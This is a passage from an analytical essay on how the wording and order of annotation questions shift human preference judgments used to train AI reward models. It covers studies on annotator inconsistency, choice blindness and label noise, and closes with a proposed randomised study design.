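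Yang and colleagues have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and decide which is more important for the user's request, instead of assigning all the weights at once. They show the model each pair in both orders and count a preference only if the model gives the same answer both times. The more important criterion should then get α times the weight of the other, where α is a number above 1 that the developer chooses. If no single set of weights satisfies all the comparisons, a calculation finds a compromise, and the model may have to reconsider its comparisons.

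Yang and colleagues report that this method agreed with known preferences more often than equal weighting did on six benchmarks, and that it led to better models after training. That is good evidence that equal weights are a poor default. But comparing items in pairs doesn't by itself prevent splitting. Suppose the model judges honesty more important than each of the three safety items on the fasting list, and the safety items equally important. Honesty then gets a weight of

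α/(α + 3)

When α is 2, honesty gets 0.4 and safety gets 0.6 in total, and answers A and B tie at 0.6. Honesty reaches the intended 0.5 only if α is 3, and with six safety items α would have to be 6. The model is given the whole list, so its choice of which item matters more can reflect overlap, but a fixed ratio limits how far it can correct for the number of items.

### Who writes the statements

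Developers can hand some of these decisions to the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. In this project, called Collective Constitutional AI, people voted on short statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own for others to vote on. The organisers wrote the first statements and removed some of the public's additions, such as duplicates. They used the results to write a set of principles and trained a language model on it.

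Participants in this project had more control than people answering a fixed survey, because they could add missing considerations to the list. The organisers' first statements could still have influenced what they thought to add. To measure that influence, the organisers would have needed to give different groups different starting statements.

Splitting a consideration into several principles can also give it more weight after the vote, when developers apply the principles. Suppose the public approves three principles about safety and one about honesty, and a developer using Constitutional AI picks one at random each time a model compares two responses. The model would then judge by safety in about three quarters of the comparisons, even if every voter cared equally about safety and honesty. Removing duplicate statements reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the three principles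 may cover different parts of safety.

Open questions don't give people a fixed list of criteria. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues used one to ask participants to imagine instructing an AI model and describe in their own words how it should behave. As examples, the question mentioned personality traits, content that people might not want to see, and the difference between "professional assistance" and storytelling. Factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness were common themes in the answers. People might have asked for professional, humanlike and harmless models without these examples, but PRISM had no version of the question that left them out, so we can't tell whether they affected the answers.

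## Whether there is an undistorted weight to recover

To say that a question distorted someone's answer, we need to know what the answer should have been. Researchers can compare a forecast of lifespan with how long people live, and the California study compared predictions with reports from students who lived there. An annotator's choice between two replies has no obvious check of this kind.

Suppose a manager asks an AI system to write a message telling her team that a colleague, Sam, will be away for a month, and mentions that Sam is being treated for depression. Reply A is warm and well written but reveals the treatment. Reply B is stiffer and says only that Sam will be away. An annotator chooses A, but she chooses B if the form first asks whether each reply protects people's privacy. Unlike the annotator who had forgotten about kidney disease, she already knew that illness is private.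 She wasn't thinking about it when she chose A.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reply A leads by a total of 0.6 points on everything except privacy, and reply B is one point better on privacy. If the annotator isn't asked about privacy, she gives it a weight of 0 and A wins by 0.6. If she is asked, she gives it a weight of 1.0 and B wins by 0.4. Which reply she "really" prefers depends on whether her real weight on privacy is above 0.6.

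### Five standards for the right weight

One candidate is the weight she uses when nobody has mentioned privacy, which is zero. A developer who wants to predict which reply people will pick at first glance should use this weight. But she may care about privacy and just not have thought of it. Comparing the replies side by side without any prompt also directs her attention, in this case perhaps to the warmth.

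Another candidate is the weight that matches how the outcome feels to those it affects. Kőszegi and Szeidl's focusing model relies on something like this. The annotator will never send the message, so her experience can't determine the weight. The manager may be pleased with a kind message, which would make the weight on privacy close to zero, while Sam may feel humiliated, which would make it large. The standard therefore gives no answer until someone decides whose experience counts.

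Experience also depends on attention. *Preference construction and preference stability* points out that what influences a choice can also influence how good the outcome feels. A manager who has just read an article about medical privacy might wince at a message she would otherwise have sent happily.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to this standard because its 87 participants judged replies that drew on their own personal information. They compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to details about them and one without. When the model was told to use those details wherever possible, participants preferred the answer with them in 34.6% of comparisons and the answer without them in 49.3%. When it was told to use them only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, the figures were 43.3% and 40.6%. Participants chose the answer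 they would prefer to receive, on a form that did not mention privacy. People may therefore object to personal details even when nobody raises privacy, although these participants may have found the details irrelevant rather than intrusive.

We could instead use the weight the annotator would settle on after thinking about everything relevant. Carlson and Bond (2006) propose a practical step toward this, which is to show people a list of possible features before they choose. Someone shopping for a backpack, for example, would first read that the bottom may be leather, nylon or rubber. Carlson and Bond expect this to prompt reactions such as "I like nylon", which then protect the choice from the influence of context. If privacy were on such a list, our annotator would probably give it some weight. But someone has to write the list, and because of the splitting effect, three items about privacy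 could get more weight than one.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to trying to work out what people would prefer if they reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In our case, it would require the annotator to already have an exact exchange rate between the warmth of a message and the exposure of Sam's illness.

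*The econ within or the econ above* defends the idea without assuming an inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. If the annotator would be furious to see her own illness announced at work, her choice of A fits badly with her other attitudes, and she has a reason to reconsider it. This is a good reason to give privacy some weight, but it doesn't determine whether the weight should be 0.5 or 0.7.

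Her later choices offer a fourth standard. If she still favours replies like B a month later, on a form that doesn't mention privacy, the weight has lasted. If she goes back to replies like A, the question had only a temporary effect. But a lasting change could mean either that the question revealed something she already cared about or that it made her care.

The last candidate is an average over forms with different question orders. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if there were many annotators like her, 65% would choose A without the privacy question and 40% would choose it after the question. A would win with 52% if half of them saw each form, but lose with 48% if two thirds saw the form that asks about privacy first. The average therefore depends on which forms the developer includes and how often each one appears.

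Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of the averaging standard. They write that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be defensible, but that a model shouldn't learn variation that depends on surface wording or presentation order. To apply this to the privacy question, a developer would have to decide whether the question is a superficial feature of the form or a fair reminder of something important.

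Reply A wins if we use the unprompted weight, and wins narrowly if we average the two forms equally. Reply B probably wins on reflection, and certainly wins if Sam's feelings decide the matter. Knowing what this annotator would choose on every possible form wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the standards serve different purposes. A company trying to predict which reply managers will pick has little reason to consider Sam's feelings, but a company that wants its system to treat third parties decently has to consider them.

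### Preferences that people construct while answering

There may be no undistorted weight to recover. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often have no ready-made preference to report. Slovic quotes a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic's evidence favours the third umpire's view, since people often form a preference only when asked for one.

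Much of that evidence comes from gambles. At a casino in Las Vegas, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs such as this one:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both gambles are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic calls this a preference reversal and suggests that naming a price focuses attention on the amounts of money, while choosing makes people rely more on the chance of winning. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes or dinners instead of cash.

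Economists suspected a flaw in the experiments and tried larger stakes, clearer instructions and other changes, but the preference reversals persisted. The reversals disappeared in experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent. Annotators also repeat their task, but they don't lose money for inconsistent answers.

In another study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The more important consideration seems to get more weight when people choose than when they adjust a number. If our annotator regards privacy as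 more serious than warmth, privacy could get more weight in a pairwise comparison than on a rating form, even if neither mentions it. So there may be no single unprompted weight either.

Slovic treats neither the choice nor the price as the true preference. He endorses the view that people who design such questions are more like architects than archaeologists, and should build something they can defend. On this view, a form that asks about privacy helps to build the annotator's answer, which doesn't necessarily spoil it. We should judge the form by whether it was a reasonable way to help her decide.

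Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that context matters but thinks researchers have drawn sweeping conclusions from unusual tasks. He argues that much of the evidence reflects how hard people find it to judge absolute values and trade-offs. In *Regarding inherent preferences*, he adds, as an assumption rather than a finding, that how much someone will like liquorice or chilli is largely determined before they first taste it, though context can hide this preference. *Preference construction and preference stability* replies that constructed preferences can still be stable, since a person could presumably build the same preference from the same materials each time.

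The annotator's judgment may combine the two. She may have a settled dislike of exposing a colleague's illness, but work out how much warmth she would give up to avoid it only when a form makes her choose. That would explain why asking about privacy changes its weight so much without making her think that privacy is bad. It would also mean that a developer can trust the direction of her preference more than its size.

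### Answers with no preference behind them

Sometimes even the direction of an answer means nothing, because the person holds no view on the matter. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their later answers to the same questions.

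Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in AI training data. They counted an annotator as inconsistent when the annotator scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It comes from 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of prompts, and only three pairs were the same request in different words. The other four differed in ways that Ghafouri and colleagues say should affect the rating. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. The PRISM figure may understate the problem, since an appendix reports about 55% for a much larger pool of pairs. However, that pool may include different replies to the same message, which people have good reason to score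 differently.

One of the four unequal pairs concerns privacy. A request about how a named school records and shares students' grades got an average harm rating of 28, while a request about the "personal details" it records, such as names and grades, got 51. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the second request more invasive because it is broader. The phrase "personal details" may also have brought privacy to mind, as the question did for our annotator, and we can't separate these explanations using the ratings.

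Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated exactly the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | What it is | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view | A greeting in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator puts a view together from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
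| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

We can't conclude from this that 57% of annotations are non-attitudes, because the sample is small and contains only inconsistent ratings. The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about, say, a greeting. But PRISM participants rated up to four replies to an opening message side by side. A participant might reasonably give the same plain greeting 100 next to three garbled replies and 50 next to a better one, and the different scores would then reflect a real preference.

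Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of PluriHarms verdicts, but they used a different measure of inconsistency. They compared how widely a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how widely random sets of the same person's ratings varied. Someone who finds some privacy requests harmless and others terrible would count as inconsistent, although they may be the more discerning judge. In simulated panels of five, 17 prompts changed classification when only the more consistent half of annotators took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The choice of annotators affects the classifications, but this doesn't establish which panel was right. Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms tested the effect of an earlier question on these ratings, so none of the figures measures a question-order effect.

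### Is it just noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better statistics could handle these inconsistencies, for example through a reward model with separate parameters for each annotator and each item. They agree that such models are available, but argue that the four types of response need different treatment. They say developers should discard or downweight non-attitudes, fix the form that produced an artefact, and interpret constructed preferences with caution. This is a good argument against treating every inconsistency alike, though a richer model could in principle treat them differently. The harder problem is that most datasets contain only one answer per person per pair, so the model can't learn to tell the types apart.

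Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with a prompt's wording and content. The link with content is weak evidence against inattention, because many of the inconsistencies occurred on greetings and thank-yous, to which people probably pay least attention. At least some of the 25 non-attitudes could be lapses by people who would have had a view if they had read more carefully.

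They reply to the objection that errors average out over a large dataset by arguing that some of the inconsistency is systematic. They concede that they don't know how common the problem is in other datasets, or whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were reversed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked them to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. They did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier researchers found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

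Missing the swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. Participants saw only one response on the justification page, so they had to remember the other to notice the change. Many pairs were probably close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. In 34.5% of cases, participants described the response they had originally chosen, so they apparently remembered something about it. In 21%, they praised features of the response they had rejected.

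Those 21% are a problem for any standard based on reflection. If people can give reasons for a choice they didn't make, our annotator's explanation that B protects Sam's privacy is weak evidence that privacy would have determined the choice had the question not been asked. Wu also cites research in which such swaps affected people's later choices between faces. Later choices are therefore a doubtful standard too, because an intervention can change the behaviour we would use to check whether it distorted anything.

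In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset after reversing some of its labels at random. For a small model, reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred response and the other one. For a larger model, the margin halved at 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of pairs a model ranks correctly, hardly changed at first. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

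This is roughly what we would expect from random reversals. If a fraction s of the labels is reversed, a true share p becomes

p′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

With p at 69% and s at 25%, the share falls to 59.5% and the log odds fall by about half, from 0.8 to about 0.4. The same response still wins, and accuracy depends only on which response wins, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a good deal of corruption.

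Reversing labels on only the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing them on the clearest 30%. Close comparisons are also the ones a question is most likely to reverse if it slightly changes a consideration's weight. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half of all labels reversed, the picks scored no better than random under a model trained on the original labels, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses increased.

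The two experiments can't be combined to estimate how corrupted real data are. The swaps came after people had chosen, so they didn't alter the original choices, and 91% is not an error rate for labels. The reversals were also random, whereas a question about privacy would push choices in one direction.

### What 68% agreement can mean

A simpler test of stability is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called that response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The 95% interval for the overall figure is about 57% to 79%, and perhaps wider because each person contributed several comparisons. Some changes were mild, since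 a move to "about the same" counted as a change.

At least two very different groups of people could produce 68%. If we ignore ties and suppose that everyone leans towards one response and picks it 80% of the time, they will agree with themselves in

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

of cases. Alternatively, people might have a completely firm preference in 36% of comparisons and toss a coin in the other 64%. They would then agree with themselves in 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68 of cases. The first group has weak preferences throughout, while the second has non-attitudes in most comparisons. One repetition can't distinguish them, but several could, because a person who leans towards a response will keep returning to it.

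### Which claims about bias survive

If no single weight on privacy is the true one, we can't say without further explanation that the question distorted or corrected the annotator's answer, but we can still say that it changed the answer. If randomly chosen annotators pick A 65% of the time without the question and 40% of the time after it, the question caused the difference, whatever the right share is. The first premise of the argument still holds, because it compares only what people do with and without a question.

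The third premise needs rewording, since it assumes a preference that exists apart from the shift. A learner with answers from only one form still can't tell which of them would have been the same on another. The practical worry also remains, since one form could produce a system that mentions Sam's treatment and another a system that doesn't, without anyone having decided which was better.

We can also call an effect a bias when no plausible standard would justify it. Appearing on the left doesn't make a reply better, so an effect of position is a bias even if preferences are entirely constructed. The effect of asking about privacy is harder to call a bias, because privacy is a legitimate reason to prefer a reply. If a developer has a specific goal, such as predicting what managers will choose without a prompt, an answer can be wrong relative to that goal, and the developer can check it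 against what managers choose.

Claims about people who answer the same way on both forms are safer still. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that researchers can identify the preferences of people who choose consistently across such changes, given some plausible assumptions. Suppose the 65% and 40% reflect settled differences between annotators, and the privacy question never moves anyone from B to A. Then 40% choose A on either form, 35% choose B on either form, and 25% switch from A to B, so the people who don't switch favour A by 40 to 35.

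Among all annotators, the share who prefer A could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, depending on what we assume about those who switch. Goldin and Reck explain that extending the result to everyone requires knowing how preferences relate to sensitivity to the change. For instance, if people who care deeply about privacy notice it without a reminder, those who switch may lean towards A. If the people who switch have no settled preference at all, the developer can't use their votes to decide whether the system should mention Sam's treatment, and will have to decide on other grounds.

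## Designing and analysing questions to limit the effect

A developer who doesn't know how much weight a consideration should get can still try to keep a question about it from affecting the overall judgment. Most available remedies try to do this. Randomising the order of questions instead lets the effect occur and makes it measurable.

### Asking the overall question first

The simplest remedy is to ask for the overall choice before mentioning any criteria, as Anand and colleagues did with speech recordings. This takes almost no extra effort, but it works only if annotators aren't already thinking about the criteria.

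Mehr and Simmons (2024), in *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations*, found that asking the overall question first may not be enough to prevent the effect. Their participants gave an overall rating to a disappointing experience, such as a restaurant meal with bad service. Those who also rated specific aspects, such as the food and the service, gave overall ratings about 0.3 stars higher on a five-star scale, even though the overall question came first on the page. Overall ratings were also higher when people only knew that questions about specific aspects would follow on a later page.

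Mehr and Simmons think people who can complain about the service separately see less need to repeat the complaint in the overall rating. Consistent with this, letting people rate bad aspects raised the overall rating in every experiment that tested it, while letting them rate good aspects raised it in only some. Asking about bad service therefore reduced its weight in the overall rating, which is the opposite of a focusing illusion.

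After their first pair, annotators know which questions follow the choice. A developer could avoid this by collecting all the choices in one round and revealing the criteria only in a second. Annotators would then have to read everything twice, and fatigue might affect the second round, as it may have in the hate speech experiment by Kern and colleagues.

Asking for a verdict first may also make it more extreme. In *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared people who rated a service before writing a review with people who wrote the review first. Those who rated first gave higher ratings to good service and lower ratings to bad service, which the researchers attribute to a greater reliance on immediate feelings. Across about 7.7 million reviews, they also found more polarised ratings on Yelp, where users rate first, than on Letterboxd, where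 they write first. But Yelp users mostly review businesses and Letterboxd users review films, so the order may not explain that difference. More extreme ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, and annotators who exaggerate the gap between two replies will still pick the same winner.

### Using different people

A developer can avoid the problem more reliably by having one group of annotators make the overall choices and another rate the criteria. This assumes that the groups are alike, which random assignment ensures on average, and that the guidelines for the overall choice don't list the criteria.

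The best evidence for it comes from another of Mehr and Simmons's experiments, in which 1,991 people imagined a disappointing restaurant. Those who gave only an overall rating averaged 2.70 on a ten-point scale, and those who also rated the food, service, ambiance and value averaged 3.43. Everyone then said how likely they were to go there or recommend it, and the two groups' answers were almost identical. The overall rating was also a worse guide to these intentions when people rated the four aspects too, correlating with them at 0.56 rather than 0.67. The intentions were hypothetical, however, and people stated them straight after the rating.

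If one group rates accuracy and another chooses between replies, the developer has to pay both groups to read the same replies. The developer also can't tell how each annotator's view of accuracy relates to their choice. Other people's ratings can partly replace this information, as they did when Chen and colleagues analysed PRISM.

### Putting other questions in between

If the same people must answer both kinds of question, a developer can separate the questions with unrelated material, which survey researchers call buffer items. This assumes that a question's influence fades as more questions follow it. *Buffer items* (1992), a working paper on question order, says that survey researchers usually make this assumption but reports findings that contradict it. Buffer items can also considerably influence the answers themselves.

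Evidence for separating the questions includes the health survey by Lee and colleagues, where the correlation with separated questions fell between the correlations for the two back-to-back orders. But a survey needs only one gap, while an annotator who judges 50 pairs would need 50, and filler questions would take up much of the paid time. The filler would also have to avoid anything that might matter when comparing replies.

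### Balancing what people think about

A form can ask about all the considerations instead of hiding them, or tell annotators to start with one they would normally leave until later.

Asking about every consideration preserves their relative weights only if the list is complete and the questions raise every weight in the same proportion. Raising every weight by the same amount can change which reply wins. Suppose accuracy, warmth and brevity have weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Reply A is two points better on accuracy, while Reply B is two points better on warmth and one point better on brevity. A leads by 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the questions double every weight, A leads by 0.4. If they instead add 0.4 to every weight, A trails by 0.2 because the smaller weights grow proportionally more.

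The experimental evidence gives little support for asking about every consideration. Mehr and Simmons's participants rated all four listed aspects of the restaurant, and their overall ratings became less informative. Angelini and colleagues' results for life satisfaction were more favourable, but they may partly reflect people averaging their own answers. Asking about everything also makes the form longer, and the developer still has to decide how finely to divide each subject.

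Reversing the natural order of queries has stronger experimental support. In the experiments that Composto and colleagues combined, controlling the order of people's thoughts cut framing effects by more than half. To use this method, a developer needs to know what annotators would think of first. Sellers reliably start with reasons to keep the mug, but one annotator may start with accuracy and another with tone. A pilot study in which people list their thoughts could show whether there is a common order. Instructions also take time, and Spälti and colleagues found that many people don't follow them.

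### Repeating items and timing answers

Other techniques help a developer find unreliable answers but don't prevent shifts in the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators to judge a small part of the dataset twice, since repeating all of it would be expensive. They don't know how much repetition is enough to improve the data appreciably.

Researchers who repeat a question assume that people judge the item afresh each time. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) point out that memory of the first question may affect the second answer. Repeated questions measure less than researchers assume if people simply recall their earlier answers, so Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, tested how well people could reproduce answers from earlier in the same survey. A longer gap between the questions makes remembering less likely but gives people more time to change their minds.

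Ghafouri and colleagues also note that consistency checks can't detect when annotators interpret a criterion differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable. The checks also miss the effect of a question if it precedes both judgments. To detect that effect, a developer has to change the form between the two judgments and, for comparison, have another group see the same form twice.

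In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated their comparisons on an unchanged form preferred the same response 68% of the time. If agreement fell to 60% when the form changed, only the 8-point drop would count as evidence that the change had an effect. With 75 comparisons in each group, that drop would be about one standard error.

Because agreement was low, the researchers tested models only on pairs where people had called one response much better. Filtering data this way gives a clearer signal and removes the close comparisons that a question is most likely to reverse, but it also leaves developers with less information about what people prefer when the choice is difficult.

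Response times are easy to record, and Xing found that, unlike choices, they contain information about how large a difference is. The method assumes that a slow answer means the comparison was close or difficult. When replies are long, people spend much of that time reading, so a developer would have to adjust for length. Even after that adjustment, response times don't show whether a question has changed the weight of a consideration.

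### What random order makes measurable

To measure the change, let d_k be how much better Response A is than Response B on consideration k. Let asked_k be 1 if the form asks about that consideration before the overall choice, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

log odds of choosing A = sum over k of (w_k + λ_k·asked_k)·d_k

where w_k is the weight without the question and λ_k is the amount the question adds. A positive λ_k means that asking about a consideration raises its weight. A negative one means that people leave it out of the overall judgment, as Mehr and Simmons's participants apparently did with bad service.

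Suppose two replies differ only in warmth, by one point. Among annotators whose form doesn't ask about warmth, 60% choose the warmer reply (log odds of 0.4). Among those whose form does ask, 69% choose it (log odds of 0.8). So w is 0.4, and λ, the increase, is also 0.4. If the developer assigned the forms at random, the question is the only systematic difference between the groups. With many pairs and several considerations, the developer can make the same comparison with a logistic regression, where λ_k is the coefficient on the product of asked_k and d_k.

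If every form asks about warmth first, asked_k is always 1 and analysts can estimate only the sum of w and λ. A sum of 0.8 could be 0.4 + 0.4, 0.8 + 0 or 1.0 − 0.2, however many answers they collect. Letting annotators choose which item to complete first doesn't help either, because people who already care about warmth may start with it.

The same data can also show whether a question affects considerations it doesn't mention. Query theory predicts that asking about accuracy lowers the weight on tone, and a developer can test this by fitting a model in which each question can change every weight. But if a question makes people read more carefully, their choices become less random and all the estimated weights rise together. A developer should therefore compare the ratios between weights as well as the weights themselves.

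The estimate does not separate a change in weight from a change in how people see the replies. Suppose the true gap in warmth is two points, but annotators see it as three after a question about warmth. With an unchanged weight of 0.4, the log odds rise from 0.8 to 1.2, and a regression that uses the true gap gives a weight of 0.6. The only direct way to learn how large the gap looks to annotators is to ask them about warmth. The distinction matters less to a developer than to a theory of attention, since the form has changed the choice either way.

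A developer also can't take λ_k from earlier research, because studies have found effects in opposite directions and the effect may depend on expertise. Mehr and Simmons found that specific questions raised overall ratings, while *Question order bias revisited* describes a study in which asking Americans about specific local services first lowered their satisfaction with local government. Experiments with a bicycle brand and running shoes in *Question-order effects in market research* suggest that people who know little about a product are likely to base their overall judgment on the attribute they have just rated. Annotators who know the subject of a reply may be less affected, so a pilot study should use the same kind of people as the main one.

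### Where counterbalancing falls short

Counterbalancing means giving different orders to randomly chosen groups. Many researchers then combine the answers and assume that the order effects cancel out.

Balancing the positions of the options works fairly well. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which people chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, respondents favoured the proposal on the left. This preference did not depend on what the proposals contained. Their features were balanced across the two positions, so the preference did not bias the estimated average effects of those features.

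The effect of a question depends on what the responses contain, because λ_k multiplies d_k. In the earlier example with weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, suppose half the annotators first answer a question about accuracy and the other half first answer one about warmth. The first question doubles the weight of its subject, and neither form asks about brevity.

| Form | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
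| No question | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy question first | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Warmth question first | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Accuracy still has one and a half times the weight of warmth, so counterbalancing has avoided bias between those two. But the weight on brevity has fallen from a third of the weight on accuracy to two ninths.

Suppose Reply A is one point more accurate than Reply B, the two are equally warm, and B is four points better on brevity. Without a question, A's log odds are 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and 45% choose it. When the accuracy question comes first, 60% choose A, and when the warmth question comes first, 45% do. A therefore wins with just over 52% of the combined choices, even though each question came first equally often.

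The two forms treat even accuracy and warmth fairly only if asking about a consideration doubles its weight. If asking added 0.4 instead, the average weights would be 0.8 and 0.6, and accuracy would have only one and a third times the weight of warmth. In the doubling case, adding a third form that asked about brevity first would keep the three considerations in proportion, because it would raise each average weight by a third. Any consideration that no form mentioned would still lose relative weight.

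### Choosing a weight after measuring the shift

After estimating w_k and λ_k, a developer can set asked_k to 0 to get scores that predict what annotators would choose without the question, or to 1 to get scores that predict what they would choose after it. In the warmth example, the weight is 0.4 without the question and 0.8 after it. The regression provides no reason to prefer either weight, because both describe how people chose.

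A separate goal can provide a reason to choose one weight over another, as predicting people's intentions did in the restaurant experiment. A developer who wants to predict which assistant people will keep using could test which weight best predicts this. The test wouldn't show how much an assistant should protect a colleague's medical privacy, because people may keep using one that neglects it.

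### A small preference study

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a planned form, which asks about accuracy and warmth, would change people's choices. The developer prepares 240 pairs of replies that differ by about two points on 1-to-5 scales for accuracy, warmth and brevity. Each combination of advantages should appear equally often, so that the more accurate reply isn't usually the warmer one too. A separate panel rates the replies to provide d_k, and each member rates only one quality.

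The developer then randomly assigns 320 other people to four groups of 80. As in Kern and colleagues' experiment, all groups judge the same material, and each person keeps the same form throughout. Everyone judges 30 pairs, with the replies in random positions.

| Group | What annotators do with each pair | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | Pick the better reply | Estimating the weights without a question |
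| Accuracy first | Rate both replies on accuracy, then pick | Estimating λ for accuracy |
| Warmth first | Rate both replies on warmth, then pick | Estimating λ for warmth |
| Choice first | Pick, then rate both replies on accuracy and warmth | Testing whether asking for the choice first prevents a shift |

The instructions for the choice-only group must not mention accuracy, warmth or brevity. The study produces 9,600 choices. At Lambert's lowest figure of a dollar each, they would cost $9,600, not counting the panel.

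The main analysis compares the weight on warmth in the warmth-first group with that in the choice-only group, and makes the same comparison for accuracy. It has to account for each person making 30 related choices. It should also compare dropout rates between groups, because if the people who leave a longer form differ from those who stay, the groups are no longer comparable. In one of Mehr and Simmons's experiments, 2.1% of people left when they had to give only an overall rating, 4.9% when they also had to rate specific aspects, and 8.2% when they had to write a review.

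Before collecting data, the developer must decide how large a shift would matter. For a pair two points apart in warmth, a λ of 0.2 for warmth would turn an even split into 60 to 40. If the true weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the similarity of each person's choices doubles the variance, a study of this size would estimate λ to within about 0.1. If there is no real effect, that is usually precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.2. Ruling out a shift of 0.1 would take about four times as many people.

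If the study finds a larger shift, the developer can collect more pairs under each form and train a separate reward model on each set, as Kern and colleagues did with their classifiers. If only the choice-first group matches the choice-only group, the developer can still ask about the criteria, but after the choice.

The result would show no problem if the 95% intervals for the changes in all three weights, including the weight on brevity, lay between −0.2 and 0.2 in both the accuracy-first and warmth-first groups. An estimated λ of 0.03 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.13 would pass. The same estimate with an interval from −0.27 to 0.33 would not, because the question could still have raised the weight on warmth by three quarters. The developer should also compare verdicts on individual pairs to check for changes in the weights on qualities that nobody measured. Two equal-sized samples of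 annotators from different groups should agree about as often as two from the same group.
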